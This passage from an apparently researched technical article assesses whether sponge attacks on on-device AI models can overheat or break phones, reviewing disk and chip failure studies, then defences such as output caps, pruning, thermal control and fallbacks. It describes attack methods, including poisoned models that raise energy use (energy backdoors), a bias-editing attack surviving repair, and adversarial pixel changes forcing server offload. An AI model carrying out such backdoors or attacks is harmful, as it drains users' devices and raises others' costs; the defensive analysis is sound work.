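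Wilcoxon gives an example of a correct calculation with little practical meaning. One type of memory chip has an activation energy of 1.13 eV and should last 10 years at 85 °C. By the equation, it would last about 1,000 years at 45 °C and 280 years at 55 °C. (The article gives 3,800 and 1,000 years, which match the equation's results for 35 and 45 °C.) Cutting a life of 1,000 years to 280 makes no difference, because something else will break the device first.

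The article also describes a citation error much like the one behind the 15 °C claim. An engineer measured how heat pipes, which carry heat away from chips, deteriorated over time. Because the results followed the Arrhenius equation, the engineer assumed they also had to follow the 10 °C rule. The resulting guideline spread through several publications, although the original measurements implied a clearly different activation energy than the rule does.

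Wilcoxon cites a comparison of electronics in two versions of the F-15 fighter jet that supports the military handbook's method. The newer F-15E supplied the equipment with air 15 °C cooler, and the mean time between failures improved by at least as much as the handbook predicted. This is useful evidence because it comes from equipment in service and involves the same temperature difference. But a new version of an aircraft can differ in other ways that affect reliability, and the handbook's success there does not carry over to a phone with different parts.

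The 2026 article in Electronics Cooling recommends the equation for designing accelerated life tests, in which engineers run parts hot to make them fail within weeks or months. It also accepts the industry's maximum temperatures, but disputes that cooling a device further and further below them keeps extending its life.

According to that article, lifetime falls by a factor of only 1.2 for each 10 °C above the maximum allowable temperature, or about 1.3 for 15 °C. It cites Wilcoxon's article for this figure, but the figure isn't there, so the low estimate is no better supported than the doubling.

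### What happened to disks in data centres

Disks are the best test of the original forecast, because data centres run huge numbers of them and record their temperatures. Operators also have a financial reason to study the question. *Temperature Management in Data Centers* (El-Sayed, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2012) cites estimates that raising a data centre's thermostat by one degree can save 2 to 5% of its energy.

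Pinheiro and colleagues followed more than 100,000 consumer-grade drives of at least nine models at Google from December 2005 to August 2006. Software read the drives' temperatures every few minutes, and the researchers counted a drive as failed if a repair team replaced it. They discarded impossible readings, such as temperatures higher than that of the sun's surface.

Over much of the temperature range, cooler drives failed more often than warmer ones. Heat was associated with more failures only at the hot end of the range and among drives that were three or four years old. The researchers say their data cannot prove that temperature has no effect, but they conclude that other factors probably matter more at moderate temperatures.

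Cold itself is unlikely to have damaged the drives. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that the pattern came from combining different drive models in one curve. Suppose model A runs at 25 °C and 4% of its drives fail each year, while model B runs at 35 °C and 2% fail. Even if temperature affects neither model, a combined graph shows the failure rate halving as the temperature rises. Pinheiro and colleagues had reported that the mix of models did not significantly affect their temperature results, but they did not publish the breakdown by model, so outsiders cannot check this.

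El-Sayed and colleagues studied later data from 19 Google data centres, covering about 272,000 disks of five models between January 2007 and May 2009. They found that failure rates rose with temperature for four of the five disk models. Below 50 °C, the increase was slower than reliability models predict and closer to linear than exponential.

They describe the increase per degree as small compared with the existing failure rate, but 15 degrees add up. The paper lists straight-line fits for ten combinations of disk model and data centre. Working out each line at 35 and at 50 °C gives the following factors:

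| Disk model | Failure rate at 50 °C divided by the rate at 35 °C, for each data centre |
|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.4, 1.4 |
| Model 2 | 1.4, 1.7 |
| Model 4 | 2.0, 2.9 |
| Model 6 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 |

One combination matches the Seagate forecast almost exactly, one exceeds it, and three show fewer failures at the higher temperature. The median is 1.4. Some of these lines may extend beyond the temperatures at which a data centre had many disks, so the extreme values are the least reliable. The spread still shows that two disk models in the same company's data centres can respond very differently to heat.

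The shape of the curve is less certain than the paper suggests. In eight of the ten cases, the straight line and the exponential curve fit the data below 50 °C almost equally well, with total errors within about 5% of each other. A gentle exponential curve looks nearly straight over such a narrow range.

Microsoft's researchers found a stronger effect. In *Impact of temperature on hard disk drive reliability in large datacenters* (2011), Sankar, Shaw and Vaid studied tens of thousands of drives in servers packed with disks and found that failures did correlate with temperature. A related 2010 report by Microsoft and the University of Virginia, summarised by the data storage blog StorageMojo (2014), accounted for where each drive sat inside its server, which may have revealed an effect that broader averages hid.

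In 2014, the backup company Backblaze found no overall correlation between temperature and failure among more than 34,000 drives of 17 models. But in one Seagate model, warmer-than-average drives failed about twice as often as cooler ones. Two other models showed very weak correlations in opposite directions.

StorageMojo partly reconciles these findings by comparing the temperatures. Backblaze's data stopped at 31 °C. In Google's 2007 data, failure rates fell as temperatures rose to almost 40 °C, while the Microsoft and El-Sayed studies both found rising rates above 40 °C. A 15 °C rise may therefore noticeably harm a warm drive but have no effect on a cool one. This is nearly the opposite of the Arrhenius pattern, in which the same rise has a larger relative effect at lower temperatures, possibly because heat causes so few failures in cool drives that failures from other causes hide its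 effect.

### Humidity and the chips in servers

*Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters* (Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues, 2016), a later Microsoft study, covered 1.07 million disks, more than all the studies above combined, in nine data centres over periods of 18 months to four years. Each year, 2.0 to 2.3% of disks failed in the hot and dry centres, 1.5 to 2.1% in the cool and dry ones, and 3.1 to 5.4% in the hot and humid ones.

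The extra failures in one humid data centre came largely from the drives' control electronics, which are exposed to the air, rather than from the sealed mechanical parts. Technicians found corrosion on the failed disks. The researchers conclude that humidity had a much stronger effect than temperature, though temperature played some part.

Humidity can even reverse the expected effect of heat, because warming air lowers its relative humidity. The researchers found that placing disks at the back of a server, where air is normally warmer after passing over other components, could greatly reduce failures in humid data centres.

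Memory chips and processors are closer to what a phone contains. El-Sayed and colleagues used data from a dozen Google data centres, at temperatures from about 15 to 60 °C, to study memory errors that the hardware could not correct. Error rates did not change with temperature on two types of server. They seemed to rise with heat on a third type and fall on a fourth, but both trends came mainly from individual data centres with unusual error rates. The researchers found no evidence that heat increased these errors or led staff to replace memory more often.

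They also studied breakdowns of whole servers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Hotter machines did not break down more often than cooler ones, but machines whose temperature varied more did. Manousakis and colleagues found that variation had no such effect on disks, so the evidence on variation is mixed.

These results do not rule out an effect of heat on phone chips. The Los Alamos temperatures spanned a range of less than 20 °C and came from sensors on the circuit board, and a phone's processor can get far hotter than its surroundings. But the results show that a figure for disks need not apply to the chips in the same building.

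Components also have different starting failure rates. In the Microsoft data, an average of 3.16% of disks failed per year, compared with 0.23% of processors and 0.17% of memory modules. Doubling these rates would add 316 failures a year among 10,000 disks and 23 among 10,000 processors.

### What a hot spell adds to the yearly risk

Suppose the claim is right and a 15 °C rise does double a phone's failure rate. The higher rate applies only while the phone is hot. A year has 8,760 hours, so if the rate is M times its normal value for h hours, the yearly risk is multiplied by about

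1 + (M − 1) × h / 8,760

Doubling the failure rate for two hours multiplies a phone's risk of failing that year by 1 + 2 / 8,760, an increase of about 0.02%. A 2% risk would become 2.0005%. If an attacker did this to a million such phones, about five would fail in addition to the 20,000 that would have failed anyway.

Manousakis and colleagues describe the same approach for disks, in which engineers weight each hot period by its length. The table applies it to longer attacks. Its last column uses a factor of 4.5, which corresponds to an activation energy of 1 eV and a rise from 60 to 75 °C:

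| Time spent hot | Increase in yearly risk if the rate doubles | Increase if the rate is 4.5 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, once | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| 10 hours, once | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2 hours every day | 8% | 29% |
| 8 hours every day | 33% | 117% |
| All year | 100% | 350% |

How long the heat lasts matters far more than the exact multiplier. A single malicious input wouldn't heat the phone for long enough to noticeably raise its risk of failure. A poisoned model in an app that runs for hours every day could do so over a year, if it really kept the phone 15 °C hotter than a clean model would.

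An attack on an idle phone heats it by more than 15 °C. If the attack keeps the chip at 75 °C instead of 30 °C, a failure process with an activation energy of 0.7 eV runs about 32 times as fast. Two hours of this would add only 0.7% to the chip's yearly risk of failure, even if that process caused every failure and the chip were idle for the rest of the year.

The failures may come after the attack has ended. In one humid Microsoft data centre, disks survived their first summer and then failed at four to five times the usual daily rate for about three months in their second. Manousakis and colleagues suggest that each humid period used up part of the disks' life, and note that other researchers have proposed a similar model for heat. A phone weakened by heat from an attack could likewise fail months later, when nobody would connect the two.

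The calculation assumes that heat only speeds up normal ageing, but a device pushed beyond its limits may fail in a different way. Two days at double the normal failure rate would add only about 0.5% to a phone's yearly risk, yet the battery in Kaspersky Lab's Loapi test bulged in that time.

### Failure data from phones

Neither sponge paper cites failure data from phones to support the 15 °C claim. Apple Canada's shutdown figures and Kaspersky Lab's damaged phone do not support it either, because neither shows how the failure rate changes with temperature.

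A better test, modeled on the disk studies, would match a manufacturer's repair records with temperature logs from the same phones and compare phones of the same model and age. It would also have to separate the effects of heat from those of heavy use, since people who run demanding apps may also drop or charge their phones more often.

Such a study could show whether phones that always run hot fail twice as often as cool ones. If 1% of cool phones failed in a year, the study would need about 2,300 phones in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual significance threshold. Detecting the effect of a single two-hour attack with the same chance and threshold would take about 30 billion phones in each group.

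## What limits the damage

Throttling slows a phone's chip to limit how hot it gets, however long an attack lasts, so an attack is far more likely to slow the phone than to break it. But throttling doesn't limit how much the phone is used, so an attack can still drain the battery and add charge cycles. The battery in Kaspersky Lab's test phone bulged after two days of constant load.

### Who can afford a slower phone

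A chat assistant can usually slow down and still write faster than people read. *EnerInfer* cites a finding that people read about 4.8 tokens per second on average. In the tests under ordinary loads, the iPhone 16 Pro still wrote about 24 tokens per second after it had slowed down, and the Galaxy S24 Ultra about 10, which are roughly five times and twice the average reading speed.

Throttling can delay the first token more than it slows later ones. In Lu and colleagues' test on a Jetson, prolonged throttling made the first token take 2.43 times as long to appear and each later token 1.11 times as long. A likely reason is that reading the prompt depends mostly on the chip's clock speed, while writing the response depends more on memory.

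A task with a deadline has a fixed amount of slack, and any slowdown beyond it makes the result late. For an app whose stages run one after another, Gu and colleagues show that an attack on one stage causes a missed deadline only if

A > 1 + (D / T − 1) / f

A is the factor by which the attack slows that stage, D is the deadline, T is the app's normal total time, and f is the stage's normal share of T. Suppose a camera filter takes 20 milliseconds per frame, 12 of them in a neural network, and has a deadline of 33 milliseconds. An attacker has to slow the network by a factor of about 2.1 to make the filter miss its deadline. If heat from earlier work has cut the whole phone to 70% of its speed, the filter already takes 28.6 milliseconds, and a weaker attack that slows the network by a factor of 1.26 is enough.

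### Cut-offs on time and energy

Some defences work much better against one kind of attack than the other:

| Defence | Attacks that add steps | Attacks that remove zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off per answer | Stops overlong runs | Misses small increases |
| Cap on output length | Sets a firm upper limit | No effect |
| Check before release | Can find models that write too much | Can find models with too few zeros |
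| Pruning or retraining | May make each step cheaper | Can restore some zeros |
| Thermal-aware control | Can delay overheating | Can delay overheating |
| Sending work to a server | Takes the load off the phone | Takes the load off the phone |

Shumailov and colleagues propose that developers measure how much time or energy natural inputs need, then set a cut-off before releasing the model. Inputs that exceed the cut-off produce an error message instead of an answer. They expect this to be enough in many cases where the threat is a drained battery. Developers of real-time systems, such as self-driving cars, have to design for the worst case and may need a fallback, such as slowing the car to a stop.

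A cut-off on energy per input would end a 10,000-token answer early, but it would not catch a model poisoned to use slightly more energy on every input. Suppose a classifier normally uses 100 millijoules per picture and the developer sets the cut-off at 150. A poisoned version that uses 110 never reaches the cut-off, although it uses 10% more energy on every picture. If the developer sets the cut-off by measuring the poisoned model, they will count the extra energy as normal use.

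Heat makes time limits unreliable. The iPhone 17 Pro took about twice as long per training step once it was hot, so a cut-off at 1.5 times the normal time would have rejected ordinary work. Energy limits are hard to enforce because, as *EnerInfer* notes, commercial devices typically can't measure the power of individual components. An app can count tokens instead, and the count doesn't depend on temperature.

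Limiting the length of each answer also doesn't limit the number of answers. Suppose a phone draws 8 watts while a model runs and 1 watt otherwise, and can sustain an average of 4.2 watts in a 22 °C room without its case exceeding the temperature limit. If the model runs for a share x of the time, the average power is 1 + 7x watts, which reaches 4.2 watts when x is about 46%. An app could keep the case within its limit by running the model in short stretches that total less than that share of the time, but some genuine heavy users would have to wait.

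### Caps on output

A cap on output tokens limits the work a language model does when generating an answer. If answers average 200 tokens, an attacker can make them at most 2.5 times as long under a cap of 500 tokens, but up to 50 times as long under a cap of 10,000.

Capping the length of answers limits how much the phone heats up. In the simple thermal model used earlier, a phone that draws 8 watts and generates 25 tokens per second warms its case by about 0.9 °C during a 500-token answer and by 14 °C during a 10,000-token one. However, a cap also cuts off long but legitimate answers, and it may stop a reasoning model before it reaches its conclusion. It doesn't limit the length of prompts, which need their own cap.

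Gu and colleagues distinguish such hard caps from softer measures, such as asking the model to be brief or training it to reason in fewer steps. These lower the average length, but an attacker may still be able to make the model exceed it.

In one test, lowering the maximum number of objects a detector could report from 300 to 10 cut the boxes left under four attacks from 152–300 to 6–8. But the software applied this limit after comparing the boxes, so that compute-heavy step may still have run in full. A limit of 10 would also discard real objects in a crowded street.

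A defence called TrackShield instead limits the objects that enter the computationally intensive step. According to Gu and colleagues, it cut tracking time under the SlowTrack attack from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds per frame on a Jetson AGX Orin. The share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. TrackShield added about 1 millisecond per frame and did not restore the tracker's accuracy under attack. At its most aggressive setting, it also lowered the accuracy score on normal video from 57 to 15.

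### Checking a model before release

The attacker in Wang and colleagues' study assumes the victim will check a model's accuracy but not its energy use. Measuring energy on a phone may not show whether a model has been tampered with, since the battery readings in that study conflicted. Counting nonzero activations is more reliable, because the same model and picture give practically the same count on a hot phone, a cold phone or a desktop computer.

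The count is of little use without a clean model of the same design for comparison, which a company that outsources its training may not have. The check would also miss an energy backdoor unless the test pictures contained its trigger. For a language model, developers could run a fixed set of prompts and compare the lengths of the answers, but this test would also miss a backdoor if the prompts didn't contain its trigger.

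### Restoring the zeros

A developer who suspects poisoning can train the model further with the attacker's formula reversed:

minimise Σ L(x, y, w) + λ Σ E(x, w)

L is again the ordinary loss, and E is the smooth count of non-zero activations. The plus sign now makes training favour zero activations. This training requires data and computing time, and too large a λ lowers accuracy. Gu and colleagues describe repair by further training as resource-intensive.

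Pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little, is simpler. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* tested it on poisoned models for wearable sensors, removing 10 to 50% of the weights or neurons. Removing 10% of the neurons clearly lowered energy use and latency while keeping accuracy similar. Heavier pruning made the models less accurate, especially when it removed neurons rather than individual weights.

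Gu and colleagues report that this reduced energy overhead from about fourfold to 1.3-fold, but the earlier doubts about the study's energy readings apply to this figure too.

Pruning also reduced the clean models' energy use, so a lower reading afterwards does not prove that the attack is gone. It is fairer to compare a pruned poisoned model with a pruned clean one. Some of the energy saving may also depend on the chip, since setting a single weight to zero saves energy only if the hardware or software can skip it. Gu and colleagues report that SkipSponge, the attack that edits a model's biases, survived a defence that combines pruning with further training.

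### Acting before the chip is hot

Built-in throttling reacts late. Lu and colleagues' Jetson did not slow down until its chip had used up most of its thermal headroom, the number of degrees left before the limit. Android's figure of the same name instead rises as the device warms.

Their system, ThermE, plans ahead. Every two seconds, it goes through three steps:

1. It estimates how much heat the processor, graphics unit and memory would produce at different clock speeds, based on the model's structure and the work waiting to be done.
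2. It forecasts the temperature of each part. The forecasts come from a small model derived from a neural network, which the researchers trained on about 267 hours of device readings and on the physics of heat flow.
3. It compares short sequences of settings, rejects any that would cross a hard temperature limit, and applies the first setting of the best sequence. Each setting combines clock speeds with a cap on the tokens processed in the next interval.

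The parts share one cooling path, so ThermE plans around whichever is closest to its limit:

H = min_j (T_limit,j − T_upper,j)

T_upper,j is a cautious upper estimate of the future temperature of part j, and T_limit,j is the limit for that part.

The researchers tested ThermE with a 14-billion-parameter language model on a Jetson AGX Orin in a 65 °C chamber, with the device's fan at 60%. They compared it with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, under the Jetson's normal throttling. ThermE shortened the wait for the first token by 41% and the time per later token by 12%. It missed its latency targets on 5.7% of requests, compared with 31.4% for vLLM and 12.3% for the best competing method.

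ThermE achieved these gains without running cooler. It first throttled after 30 seconds, compared with 63 for vLLM, and its graphics unit drew 24.8 watts, about 50% more than vLLM's and several times what a phone can sustain. The test supports planning ahead for heat, but the same settings would not suit a phone.

Lu and colleagues did not test an attack. ThermE could spread the extra tokens of a long answer over more time, but its cap applies to each interval, so it would not end the answer. ThermE's heat estimate for a poisoned model might be wrong at first, because it is based on the model's structure and not on the number of zeros. Temperature readings should then correct part of the error.

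*EnerInfer* applies a similar idea to phones. It forecasts the shell's temperature up to 21 seconds ahead, with an average error of 0.16 °C, and changes the clock speeds if the shell is about to overheat. In a test that started at 37 °C, this let a phone generate 28% more tokens before reaching the limit than it did with its energy-saving setting alone. Without a minimum speed, the phone stayed below 42 °C for over 350 seconds, compared with 40 seconds at the default setting. Regular pauses are a worse option for sustained work, because every pause schedule tested on the iPhone 17 Pro reduced the work done per hour.

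Such control slows the phone's heating, but it would also let an attacker's long answer run for longer before the phone gets hot. It therefore works best with a cap on output.

### Fallbacks that an attacker could trigger

An app on a hot phone can switch to a smaller model or send the question to a server. Either can reduce the heat from both kinds of attack, but a smaller model may give worse answers, and a server needs a connection and access to the user's data. Factors other than heat also affect the choice. Koul's router learned to send every question to a server unless its training explicitly rewarded keeping questions on the phone.

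An attacker can also target a fallback. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, attacked a system that keeps a picture on the device when a small classifier is confident and otherwise sends it to a server. The system measures confidence by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. The researchers narrowed this gap by changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which raised the share of pictures sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. In a simulation of a server near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests grew about tenfold.

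Language models have similar weak points. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes attacks that make a chain of models pass a question on to its more expensive models. *RerouteGuard* (2026) studies routers that choose between a free local model and a paid one, and reports that a fully successful attack doubles the cost.

These switches respond to the input, not to temperature, so they don't show that an attacker could trigger a heat-based fallback. The phone measurements suggest that this is possible, but it would take minutes of heavy load instead of one altered picture. Because Apple's thermal state lags behind the phone's speed, an app that waited for the state to return to "nominal" could keep sending questions to a server for about 20 minutes after an iPhone 17 Pro had regained most of its speed for short tasks. In that time, private questions could leave the phone and server fees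 could add up.

Limits on server use reduce the damage from an attack but also affect honest users. In the *GateDrain* tests, a shared limit on all unidentified users cut the delay for the slowest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds during a flood of fake accounts. It also raised the share of unidentified users' legitimate requests that were refused from 2.8% to 52.1%. A refused device could still use the answer it had already computed, but a hot phone that contacts the server first would have to compute one slowly or show an error.

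### What a proper test would record

A test of whether an attack overheats a phone, and whether a defence helps, needs more than battery percentages and average times:

| Measurement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Energy per inference, from current and voltage | The battery percentage is too coarse |
| Tokens or non-zero activations per inference | Shows whether the attack added work, regardless of heat |
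| Chip and case temperature | The chip warms in seconds and the case in minutes |
| Clock speeds | Separates throttling from extra work |
| Latency of every answer, in order | An average hides when the slowdown began |
| Room temperature, starting temperature and battery charge | Each can change when the phone slows down |
| Missed deadlines, cut-off answers and use of fallbacks | Shows what the user actually loses |

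The test should compare three loads: ordinary inputs at their usual pace, ordinary inputs that keep the phone as busy as the attack does, and the attack itself. Comparing the attack with the second load separates the effect of the malicious inputs from that of steady work. Each run should last at least 45 minutes so that the phone's speed can settle. The researchers should run the loads in random order, let the case return to room temperature between runs, and repeat each load often enough to detect the difference they expect.

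They should then repeat the test with the defence switched on, against an attacker who knows about it. Gu and colleagues report that in the confidence-based system, twelve simple ways of cleaning up images, such as JPEG compression, all failed against attackers who took them into account, and the share of pictures sent to the server went back up to at least 99.8%.
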